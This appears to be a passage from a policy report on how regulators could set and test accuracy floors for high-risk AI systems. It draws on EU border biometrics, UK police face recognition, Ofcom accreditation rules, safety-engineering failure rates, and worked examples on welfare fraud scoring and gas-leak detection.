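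If the paperwork is in order, the authority can work out what the floors imply. Assume that students cheat in 2% of exams. In 10,000 exams, a system that just meets the floors would detect 120 of the 200 cheats and flag 490 honest students, so about four in five flags would be wrong. The system would be better than no monitoring only if catching one cheat were worth wrongly flagging about four honest students. The company may be able to justify that trade-off if a teacher watches each recording before anyone contacts the student, but its case would be much weaker if a flag automatically cancelled the exam. The authority can ask for the justification in writing and compare it with the risk assessment.

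A comparison with rival products would strengthen the case, since the Act requires providers to take account of the state of the art. The authority could also have the system tested. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request testing when they cannot tell from the documents whether a system discriminates. Since the 2026 amendment, these bodies must get the documents through the market surveillance authority rather than directly from the provider.

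Under Article 82, an authority can require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This last resort matters especially if a procedural standard protects the provider. The authority would have to prove that the system's errors put people's rights at risk, but not that 60% was an inappropriate level of accuracy. It would still need evidence of harm, and wrongly flagged students are easier to find than exams in which the system missed cheating. The power is therefore likely to work better against low specificity than against low sensitivity.

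Fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extends this to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. A court might hesitate to uphold a heavy fine for missing an accuracy level that no official document had defined, so orders to correct a product may be more useful than penalties.

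Enforcement could also eventually produce numeric thresholds. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. Under the 2026 amendment, a company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. If a provider made a binding commitment to keep its system's false positive rate below 1%, the AI Office could fine it for exceeding that rate. The AI Office must also publish the main content of such decisions, so competitors would learn what level it had accepted. The Act gives no equivalent procedure to national authorities, which will supervise most of the exam monitors, recruitment tools and police systems that companies build without a general-purpose model of their own.

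## Accuracy requirements that already exist outside medicine

Regulators outside medicine have also had to decide how often a system may be wrong. The European Commission set numeric limits for EU border checks. British police forces picked a cut-off after independent tests, and Britain's online safety regulator chose an audit. Safety engineers calculate a maximum failure rate from the harm a failure would cause.

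### Fingerprints and faces at the EU border

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (European Commission, 2019) sets maximum error rates for fingerprint and face matching in the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records when travellers from outside the EU arrive and leave on short stays. Border authorities began using the system in October 2025.

The system is used for verification, which compares a traveller with the one stored record that should be theirs, and identification, which searches the whole database to see whether the traveller is already there, perhaps under another name. In both, a "case" is a true match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system reports as a match, or one minus specificity. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own record that the system fails to match, or one minus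 sensitivity. The Commission uses different names for the equivalent rates in identification, but the table treats them together.

| Task | Method | False positives fixed at | Missed matches must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Fingerprints | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Verification | Face | 0.05% | 1% |
| Identification | Fingerprints | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Identification | Face and fingerprints together | 0.1% | 1% |

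A 1% limit on missed matches is the same as a minimum sensitivity of 99%. In each row, the minimum applies only at the cut-off that produces the stated false positive rate.

Of the two false positive rates, the one for identification is far harder to meet, although they look similar. At a false match rate of 0.05%, a search through 10,000 other people's records would return about five wrong matches. To limit wrong results to one search in 1,000 in a database of 100 million people, the system could wrongly match only about one comparison in 100 billion. The same legal limit becomes harder to meet as the database grows.

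In verification, the worse error is usually a false positive, which lets an impostor through, whereas a missed match sends a genuine traveller to an officer for a manual check. In identification, both errors can be serious. A missed match may let in someone whom another country has already refused, and a wrong match may attribute a stranger's overstay to an innocent traveller. *Policy brief biometric evaluation*, from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, mentions denial of entry among the possible results of decisions based on biometric matching.

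The Commission does not derive its numbers from these harms. In the preamble, it calls the quality and reliability of biometric data key to the system's success, describes the decision as consistent with international aviation standards, and notes that a committee of member states supported it. The limits seem to reflect what each technology can achieve. A wrongly rejected traveller suffers the same delay whether the face or the fingerprint check failed, yet the limit on false rejections is twice as high for faces. The FDA made a similar allowance for influenza tests that use weaker technology. Member states may also have negotiated over the values, but the decision contains no record of that.

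The monitoring rules are stricter than those for most diagnostic tests. At least once a month, eu-LISA must measure the error rates on a representative sample of real border crossings. It counts false positives by removing a traveller's own record from the database and checking whether a search returns somebody else. It counts misses by leaving the record in and checking whether the search finds it. eu-LISA can do this because the system can confirm a traveller's identity with one biometric and then test the other. A hospital has no equally easy way to find the patients its software missed. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that an undetected impostor could be among the travellers eu-LISA counts as genuine.

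The system's performance against these limits is harder to establish because the monitoring rules do not require eu-LISA to publish its monthly results. The rules also do not specify what happens if the error rates exceed the maximums. EU law separately requires a report on the system's technical functioning two years after operations begin, so official figures may not appear until late 2027.

### Police face recognition

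No British law appears to set a minimum accuracy for police face recognition, but police forces do have a legal reason to test it. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex.

The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's national measurement institute, tested facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The tests covered live cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, searches with a still image after an event, and photographs an officer takes to identify someone on the spot. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the forces already knew from US tests that the algorithm performed well, and wanted to know how it would perform in operational conditions.

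The software scores the similarity of two faces from 0 to 1. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in performance between demographic groups at a cut-off of 0.6. In live use at that setting, the software detected 89% of the people on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000, about one in 6,000 other passers-by triggered a false alert. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that Tony Mansfield, who presented the laboratory's findings to Parliament, said the system started to show a bias against Black people at lower cut-offs. He did not believe the police used those settings.

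The tests therefore gave the police a reason to choose a particular cut-off, but they did not set a minimum accuracy requirement. Nobody had to work out how many wrong stops one correct identification would justify. Suppose 60,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The laboratory's figures imply about nine correct alerts and ten false ones, so an officer who acted on every alert would be wrong about half the time. That might be tolerable if the officer only compares two photographs and lets the person walk on, but it would be much harder to defend if the officer makes an arrest.

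The finding of no significant difference is also weaker than it sounds, because a high cut-off produces few false alerts to compare. In a test with equal numbers of Black and white participants and ten false alerts, chance alone would give one group or the other at least seven of them about a third of the time. To rule out a serious disparity, a regulator would have to state the largest difference it would accept and require a study big enough to exclude anything larger.

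Police use a different system, made by Cognitec, to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. DIGIT reports that the National Physical Laboratory found false positive identification rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would wrongly suggest someone 550 times if the people were Black and four times if they were white. The laboratory found the higher rates in what it called a limited set of circumstances.

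Software with this problem could still pass a single accuracy floor. If 90% of searches concerned white people, 6% Asian people and 4% Black people, the overall false positive rate would be just under 0.5%. The software would pass a specificity floor of 99.5%, which the EU sets for laboratory HIV tests, while wrongly matching more than one in 20 Black people.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a biased version of the software after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. Reducing false matches predictably loses some leads. Keeping the biased version spared the forces that loss but left more people at risk of being wrongly suggested as suspects. Operational demand shaped this choice more than any published weighing of the two harms did.

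The government commissioned the Cognitec test in winter 2023 to help police understand and reduce bias and to inform future investment, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. The results emerged in December 2025, alongside plans to expand the technology's use. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the data protection regulator was considering its next steps in response to the findings. Also in December 2025, the government published a *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test of an algorithm from Idemia, which the government intends to use in a new national matching service.

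More tests have followed the same model. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, the laboratory tested Corsight's live system with the method and dataset from its NEC test. The two products are therefore directly comparable. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (May 2026) reports that the force commissioned two independent studies of its algorithm, one from the laboratory and one from the University of Cambridge. The force presented testing as its own decision, made in light of national police guidance and case law.

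### Detecting terrorism and child abuse material

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to Article 15 of the AI Act. It lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order an online service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse content. To be accredited, the technology must meet "minimum standards of accuracy", which the government approves after advice from Ofcom. The Online Safety Act does not define accuracy.

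In *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), Ofcom proposed auditing each developer's evidence and asked whether to add independent performance testing. With that testing, Ofcom would have grouped products by type of harm and type of data, tested each group under the same conditions, and set numeric floors based entirely on how the applicants performed. It would have updated the floors as better products arrived.

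Ofcom also gave reasons for not writing fixed numbers into the standards. It had found no precedent for an agreed accuracy standard for this technology. Results from different datasets are often impossible to compare, so a number would mean little without a standard test. A reference standard is also hard to set, because there is no universally accepted definition of terrorism and experts may disagree about the correct label.

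In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government to rely on the audit alone, without performance testing. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) explains that testing might have added cost and complexity and deterred developers from applying. Accreditation is voluntary for developers, and Ofcom cannot order a service to use an accredited product if none exists. One respondent had argued that terrorism and child abuse material needed separate treatment. A single error rate would probably not have suited both. Ofcom agreed that the two kinds of material differ but replied that standards based on principles could cover both.

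The numbers in the recommended standards measure the quality of a developer's evidence. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) divides the audit into four principles (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability), each with several objectives. For each question under an objective, an assessor awards five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence. A product must score at least 80 out of 100 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective, and 60 on each principle and overall.

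If the objective for performance metrics had five questions, a developer could pass with four full answers and one missing, but not with three full answers and two limited ones. The developer must report the false positive rate and show that the product can detect the relevant content, but the standards set no maximum false positive rate and no minimum sensitivity. A well-documented product that misses 40% of illegal images could in principle outscore a more accurate one with sparse documentation. The assessor would have to prevent this by judging the results too poor for the product to be suitable for use, and the standards do not specify how good the results must be.

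That gap matters because almost everything people upload is lawful. Suppose users post 100 million images a day and one in 100,000 is illegal. A product with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 900 of the 1,000 illegal images and about 100,000 lawful ones, so fewer than 1% of the images it flagged would be illegal.

Ofcom replies that accreditation is only the first step. Before ordering a service to use a product, it must decide that the order is necessary and proportionate, and it expects to consider the false positive rate then. It may also test the product on that service. This division is reasonable because prevalence and the consequences of a false positive vary between services, but it leaves accreditation dependent on developers' own tests. Ofcom noted that it would have no straightforward way to know whether a developer had run a required test honestly, and that self-certification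 alone was unlikely to be robust.

The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

Ofcom also uses codes of practice to recommend detection technology to many services at once. Smith (2025), a lawyer, objected to an earlier version of these proposals on legal grounds in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*. He argued that a restriction on speech must rest on rules whose effects people can predict, and that Ofcom had described a way of evaluating technology without giving concrete parameters. He added that it would not take many false positives to interfere disproportionately with free expression. A numeric floor would partly answer this objection by limiting how many lawful posts a service wrongly blocks, but users still could not predict whether a particular post would be blocked.

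The objection is now more pressing. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the online safety minister's statement of 16 November, announced a new code on such technology. Ofcom recommends that relevant services use it to detect child abuse images not previously identified, which is harder than matching copies of known ones.

### "Highly effective" age checks

Ofcom also chose a process for age checks on pornography. The Online Safety Act requires these checks to be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom interprets this to mean that a method must be technically accurate, robust in real conditions, reliable and fair. The law firm Wiggin's summary, *Age assurance Ofcom publishes guidance*, explains that reliability includes giving the same output for the same input, and that fairness includes avoiding lower accuracy for particular ethnic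 groups. Ofcom set no maximum share of children who may get through.

A numeric threshold would be easier to justify for age estimation than for terrorism content. A date of birth is an excellent reference standard, and a laboratory could measure how many 16-year-olds a face-scanning system misclassifies as adults. The trade-off is also milder, because a site can set the cut-off at an estimated age of 25 and let adults who look younger prove their age another way. Those adults mainly face some inconvenience and loss of privacy. A regulator could therefore require high sensitivity in detecting children without shutting out many adults.

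Without a numeric threshold, sites have to learn partly from enforcement what the law requires. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, had met its duty to keep children from seeing pornography. A decision could show other sites what Ofcom considers inadequate, but it would come only after children have used the service.

### Maximum failure rates in safety engineering

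Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, to set a numeric reliability requirement based on the consequences of failure. They estimate how often a dangerous situation would arise without the system and how severe the harm would be, then decide how often they could tolerate that harm. They calculate the required reliability by comparing the two frequencies.

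Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would rise to a dangerous level once every five years, and that an explosion would probably kill a worker. If the company will tolerate one such explosion in 10,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 2,000 dangerous pressure rises. In diagnostic terms, the sensitivity floor is 99.95%. The standard groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels:

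| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Hours per dangerous failure, for systems in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 million to 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 million to 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100 million to 1 billion |

The tank needs a level 3 system. This requirement follows more directly from the consequences of a missed case than any other in this section, but the calculation still starts from a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, generally treats a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 as the limit for workers and one in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public. A society could choose different limits, and the required failure rate would change in proportion.

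The levels limit only dangerous failures, so they set no minimum specificity. Needless shutdowns lose a plant's owner money, so the owner has a reason to prevent false alarms. The owner of an exam monitor has less reason to prevent them, because the students bear most of the harm.

The method is hard to apply to systems that learn from data. The failure rates in the table mainly suit hardware, whose parts wear out or break at measurable rates. Conventional software fails because of mistakes in the specification or the code, so for software the standard prescribes careful development methods, stricter at higher levels, rather than relying on a failure rate. Those methods assume that engineers can specify the correct behaviour and trace it through the code. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, and a neural network has no line of code for recognising one that an inspector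 could check.

Testing is a poor substitute at these levels. Engineers would need about 6,000 independent trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a learned system misses no more than one dangerous event in 2,000. For a level 3 system in constant use, they would need at least 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions of use. A camera system that always misses people in wheelchairs may score well in a test that includes few wheelchair users, then fail repeatedly outside a hospital.

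Hardware engineers can often reach a low failure rate by combining less reliable parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 50 demands, both fail together once in 2,500. Two neural networks trained on similar images are likely to miss the same unusual cases, so multiplying their error rates would overstate the protection. A more reliable design backs up the AI with a conventional device. In the chemical plant, AI could adjust the pressure for efficiency while a mechanical valve opens at a fixed limit. The valve would then have to meet most of the safety requirement, and the AI could be much less accurate than if it worked alone.

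## Two worked thresholds for non-medical high-risk systems

The steps that produce an accuracy floor for a diagnostic test also work for software that flags welfare claims and for a gas-leak detector, given the necessary inputs. Both examples use assumed inputs. For welfare, several well-documented cases show how realistic those assumptions are.

### A flag that stops a payment, and a flag that opens a review

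Suppose an authority receives 100,000 claims a year, 1% of them are irregular, and the software has a sensitivity of 60%. The software then flags 600 irregular claims and misses 400. Suppose also that a flag stops payment at once, and that wrongly stopping an honest claimant's payment does four times as much harm as catching an irregular claim does good. Without the software, the authority would stop no payments, so all 600 correct flags are gains. They can offset at most 150 wrongful stops. Since there are 99,000 honest claims, specificity must be at least 99.85%.

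If the only change is that payment continues while a caseworker checks the flagged file, a needless check does 0.05 units of harm, compared with a gain of 1 unit from catching an irregular claim. The same 600 gains can then offset 12,000 needless checks, so the floor falls to 87.9%.

The software and the claims are the same in both versions, so a provider cannot set a floor until its intended purpose specifies what the authority may do with a flag.

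The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The AI Act's high-risk rules still apply to the software when a caseworker makes the decision. If reviews often delay payment, 0.05 is too low.

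### Checking prevalence and sensitivity against Amsterdam's model

Amsterdam spent several years developing Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and sent the riskier ones to investigators. A council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's own figures are similar. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of claimants and more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, so the city confirmed problems for fewer than 3.5% of claimants. The true share could be higher, because nobody investigated the rest. Assuming a prevalence of 1% is therefore cautious, since a lower prevalence makes the floor stricter.

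The assumed sensitivity is slightly optimistic. The error rates in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* imply that the city's first model had a sensitivity of about 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for others. Its specificity was 74% and 56% respectively, both well below even the 87.9% floor for reviews.

Most of the model's flags were still correct, because about half of the claims in that data were irregular. If only 3% of claims were irregular and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in 20 would be correct for Dutch applicants and one in 25 for others. A provider that reports only the share of correct flags in its test data could make a poor model look useful.

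The city adjusted the training data to reduce the model's bias against applicants with a migration background, then tested the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The bias also reversed, making the model more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city ended the pilot that November.

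### How harmful is a wrongful stop?

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) reports that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority suspended payments to parents its risk model selected and investigated them. The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Some families fell into debt or poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. A weight of four looks too low for harm on that scale.

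Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people by demanding money back. It used an automated rule rather than a learning system, and relied on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly across the year even if they had worked only part of it. *Accountability and justice* (2022), a Senate committee report calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission that later investigated it wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging alone to raise debts until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).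 An accuracy floor without conditions for withdrawing the system would not have prevented that delay.

A recent British case provides enough numbers to test the weight. Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, opened 23,794 enquiries into families whose travel records suggested that they had left the country, and stopped their Child Benefit. Its checked figures, in the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), show that about 9,600 of these families (40%) had received the benefit incorrectly and about 14,200 had not. With a weight of four, 9,600 correct stops would justify only 2,400 wrongful ones. The exercise did more good than harm only if each wrongful stop did less than about two thirds as much harm as each correct stop did good.

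HMRC's specificity was probably very high. About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). If HMRC screened them all, its specificity was about 99.8%, only slightly below the floor of 99.85%, even though three in five stops were wrong.

The system HMRC used also differed from the one it had tested, because the pilot checked payroll tax records to see whether a parent was still working in the UK and the expanded exercise did not, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. The definition of a case was uncertain too. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that in January HMRC had confirmed only 1,109 families as non-compliant, while another 5,600 had not replied and were presumed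 abroad. A provider has to decide before the study whether a failure to reply counts as proof of non-compliance.

The authority that saves the money should not choose the weights by itself. Amnesty International found that the Dutch tax authority had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its operation, which rewarded it for seizing money whether or not the accusations were right. HMRC estimated a return of £14 for every £1 spent on its travel checks, but that figure does not measure the harm a wrongful stop does to a family.

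Surveys could give claimants a say, but the results depend on who takes part. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) asked 987 people in the United States to choose between public servants and a faster but less accurate AI system for welfare decisions. Those answering from their own perspective accepted an increase of about 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved. Welfare claimants were more averse to the AI than other respondents at all 36 combinations of speed and accuracy. A survey of the general public would therefore probably give too little weight to wrongful decisions.

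### Which assumption changes the welfare floor most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The numbers of false positives are per 100,000 claims.

| Assumption changed | Minimum specificity if a flag stops payment | Wrongful stops allowed | Minimum specificity if a flag opens a review | Needless reviews allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.85% | 150 | 87.9% | 12,000 |
| Prevalence of 3% | 99.54% | 450 | 62.9% | 36,000 |
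| Sensitivity of 30% | 99.92% | 75 | 93.9% | 6,000 |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 99.77% | 225 | 81.8% | 18,000 |
| Twice the harm per false positive | 99.92% | 75 | 93.9% | 6,000 |
| Ten times the harm per false positive | 99.98% | 15 | 98.8% | 1,200 |

Halving the sensitivity has the same effect as doubling the harm of a false positive, because the number of false positives allowed is the number of irregular claims detected divided by that harm. The harm matters most because its plausible range is so wide. Prevalence might reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 3.5%, but a false positive does 80 times as much harm if a flag stops payment as it does if the flag opens a quick review. Better data would narrow the range for prevalence, but changing what the authority does after a flag has a much larger effect and requires no improvement to the software.

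The calculation also assumes that nobody would check claims if the software were not used. But if caseworkers already catch 500 of the 1,000 irregular claims and needlessly investigate 3,000 honest claimants, software that opens reviews with a sensitivity of 60% would need a specificity of about 95% to do at least as well.

### Why reviews may also need a cap

At a specificity of 87.9%, the authority reviews about one honest claimant in eight, and the benefits only just balance the harms. The formula also assigns the same harm to the 12,000th needless review as to the first. But more reviews lengthen the queue, so claimants may wait longer for their money. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants during its first rollout, according to the National Audit Office. If a backlog raised the harm of a needless review from 0.05 to 0.5, the specificity floor would rise to 98.8%.

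An authority can guard against this with a cap, much as the sore-throat researchers capped antibiotic prescriptions, but the cap should count only needless reviews. A cap of 2,000 per 100,000 claims would require a specificity of about 98%. For comparison, Amsterdam's caseworkers would needlessly investigate more than 3,500 people per 100,000 at the rates the city reported.

Proving that the software meets these floors would take a large study. If the software's true sensitivity is 70%, the study needs about 195 irregular claims to have a good chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 60%. At a prevalence of 1%, investigators would have to check about 19,500 claims to find that many, 12 times as many as Amsterdam's pilot scored. They could check the files without affecting anyone's payment. Amsterdam's investigators rechecked flagged applications this way before the pilot, but a study of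 sensitivity must also include applications that the software did not flag.

### A detector that may miss one gas leak a year

For a safety system, a tolerable number of missed cases is a more natural starting point than a ratio of harms. If a gas company has 200 leaks a year and will accept missing one of them on average, its detector needs a sensitivity of at least 99.5%.

A detector exactly at the floor would miss one leak a year on average, but it would miss two or more in about one year in four. The company should also justify the limit by the consequences of a missed leak. If one missed leak in 500 caused an explosion, accepting one miss a year would mean accepting an explosion every 500 years on average.

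The European Commission cites an AI system that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown as an example of a safety component. It does not consider software high-risk if the software only predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance and separate safety systems keep working.

The company also needs a limit on false alarms, which can cut off heating and lead staff to ignore the detector. Specificity is an awkward measure of false alarms because a detector takes readings constantly. If 100 detectors each take one reading a minute, a specificity of 99.99% would still produce more than 5,000 false alarms a year. A maximum number of false shutdowns per year would be easier to understand and check.

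### Testing with simulated leaks

To show a sensitivity of 99.5% with 95% confidence, a detector must find 598 test leaks without missing any. Even a detector with a true sensitivity of 99.9% would have only a 55% chance of doing this. A fairer test would use about 1,550 leaks and allow up to three misses, which would give the same detector a better than 90% chance of passing.

At 200 leaks a year, collecting 598 real ones would take three years, and the sample would leave out leaks that nobody found. Engineers can instead release a known amount of gas at a known place and time, which provides an excellent reference standard.

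Simulated leaks may be too easy to detect or too similar to each other. Detecting 598 releases of gas from the same pipe on calm days is weak evidence that the detector will find a leak from a corroded joint in high wind. The test should vary the size and position of the leak, the weather and the age of the sensors, and include leaks near the smallest size the detector is claimed to find. If 5% of real leaks are of a kind missing from the test and the detector misses half of those, it would miss at least five leaks a year, even with a perfect test result.

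Results from real use can reveal such gaps, but slowly. Even finding all 200 leaks in the first year would show, with 95% confidence, only that sensitivity was at least 98.5%.

### What a back-up sensor changes

| Assumption changed | Minimum sensitivity of the AI detector | Test leaks needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 598 |
| 100 leaks a year | 99.0% | 299 |
| 400 leaks a year | 99.75% | 1,197 |
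| Five missed leaks a year | 97.5% | 119 |
| One missed leak in ten years | 99.95% | 5,990 |
| 99% confidence | 99.5% | 919 |
| Back-up sensor finds 90% of leaks the AI misses | 95.0% | 59 |

The tolerated number of misses has the widest plausible range, so it affects the floor most. The company can estimate the number of leaks from its records, but the number it may miss can only be set by judging how much harm is acceptable.

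A back-up sensor also allows the AI to miss more leaks. If the sensor finds 90% of the leaks that the AI misses, the AI can miss ten leaks a year and only one will escape both. But finding 90% of those leaks is harder than finding 90% of all leaks. If both devices miss gas that the wind carries away from them, the sensor might find only half of the AI's misses, and five leaks a year would escape. Testing the AI on 59 leaks cannot rule this out. The company would have to test the combination on 598 leaks or have strong evidence about how the two devices fail.

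A back-up can also affect whether the AI Act's accuracy requirement applies. The European Commission says assessors deciding whether an AI system in critical infrastructure is a safety component should consider whether a back-up could prevent the harm. A gas company with a good back-up might therefore argue that its detector is not high-risk and needs no accuracy floor under the Act. That argument should depend on the same evidence about how the two devices fail, and it would be weaker for a detector that shuts off the gas itself.

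### A specimen acceptance statement

A provider could explain its reasoning in a short statement in the technical documentation. The example below is for welfare software that only opens reviews, and all its numbers are assumptions. A statement for the gas detector would give the tolerated number of missed leaks and a yearly limit on false shutdowns instead of the weights.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
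| Purpose | The software flags new benefit applications for a caseworker to review. The authority must not delay, reduce or stop a payment because of a flag. |
| Population | All new applications to the authority, about 100,000 a year. We assume that 1% are irregular. |
| Definition of a case | Two investigators who cannot see the software's score agree that the application contains an error that changes the applicant's entitlement. A failure to reply is not enough. |
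| Weights | Catching an irregular claim counts as 1 and a needless review as 0.05. A panel that includes benefit claimants reviews these weights every year. |
| Floors | Sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 98%. The weights alone would require a specificity of 87.9%; the higher figure limits needless reviews to about 2,000 a year. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bounds must meet both floors. For each group by sex, nationality and parenthood, the bound for specificity must be at least 97%. |
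| Study | Investigators check a random sample of 19,500 past applications that we did not use in training, without consequences for applicants. We fix the cut-off and data sources beforehand. With 195 irregular claims in the sample, the software must detect at least 129 and flag no more than 353 honest ones. |
| Monitoring | Each year, investigators check 2,000 unflagged applications at random. We expect about eight to be irregular if sensitivity is at the floor. |
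| Conditions for withdrawal | We suspend the software if it flags more than 3% of applications in a quarter, if fewer than 15% of its flags prove correct, if the yearly check finds more than 14 irregular claims, if any group falls below its floor, if a data source changes without a new test, or if the authority uses a flag to stop a payment. |
| Conditions for restarting | The software passes a new study, and the authority then keeps the number of reviews low until live results confirm the improvement. The authority corrects any wrongful decision and backdates the payment. |

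## Where the diagnostic method fails for non-medical decisions

The welfare and gas-leak calculations rest on five assumptions: someone can find out which cases were real, the harms of false positives and false negatives can fairly be added together, using the system does not change the outcome, deployers apply it to similar populations, and one set of floors can treat different groups equally. Medicine meets these assumptions imperfectly, and some decisions under the AI Act hardly meet them at all.

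### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have appeared in court if released, and an employer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions select which outcomes anyone can observe.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem at a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment records showed whether the software was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants the officers had refused and the software would have approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate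 how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants.

Software's sensitivity can be very uncertain when some outcomes are never observed. Suppose courts release 7,000 of 10,000 defendants, and 700 of them miss a hearing. The software had flagged 490 of those 700, an apparent sensitivity of 70%. It had also flagged half of the 3,000 defendants who were detained. If all the flagged detainees and none of the others would have missed a hearing, its true sensitivity is 90%. If all the unflagged detainees and none of the flagged ones would have, it is 22%. Even if at most 30% of the detainees would have missed a hearing, sensitivity could be anywhere from 31% to 87%. A larger study would not narrow this range, because it comes from the detainees' unobserved outcomes rather than sampling error.

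*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, because the rest were in custody. The paper compares models trained with five ways of handling the detainees' unknown outcomes, ranging from assuming that all of them would have appeared to assuming that none would. On defendants with known outcomes, all the models scored about 10 or 11 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. But their predictions differed, and depended more on how the unknown outcomes were handled than on the type of model. A study of released defendants alone therefore could not show which model to trust.

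Medicine has this problem too. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines predictions of recovery for 2,676 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. The true outcome was known for only 38.3%, because the others died after doctors withdrew life support. Models built using ten different ways of handling the unknown outcomes performed similarly on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that this undermines the case for using such models in high-stakes decisions.

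Medicine has remedies for imperfect reference standards, but they may not work elsewhere. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect standard. The table lists four common remedies and whether each would work outside medicine.

| Remedy | What it requires | Where it could work outside medicine |
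|---|---|---|
| Check a sample with the best standard and correct for the rest | Freedom to check people whatever their score | Benefit claims; hiring, if employers interview some low scorers; not detention |
| Fill in missing results from similar people | Records of everything that influenced who was checked | Some CV screening; rarely courts, where judges see more than the file |
| Combine several imperfect tests | A sound model of how the tests' errors are related | Rarely, because most predictions use the same records |
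| Ask a panel of experts | Experts who can recognise a case | Exam recordings; much less for what a person would have done |

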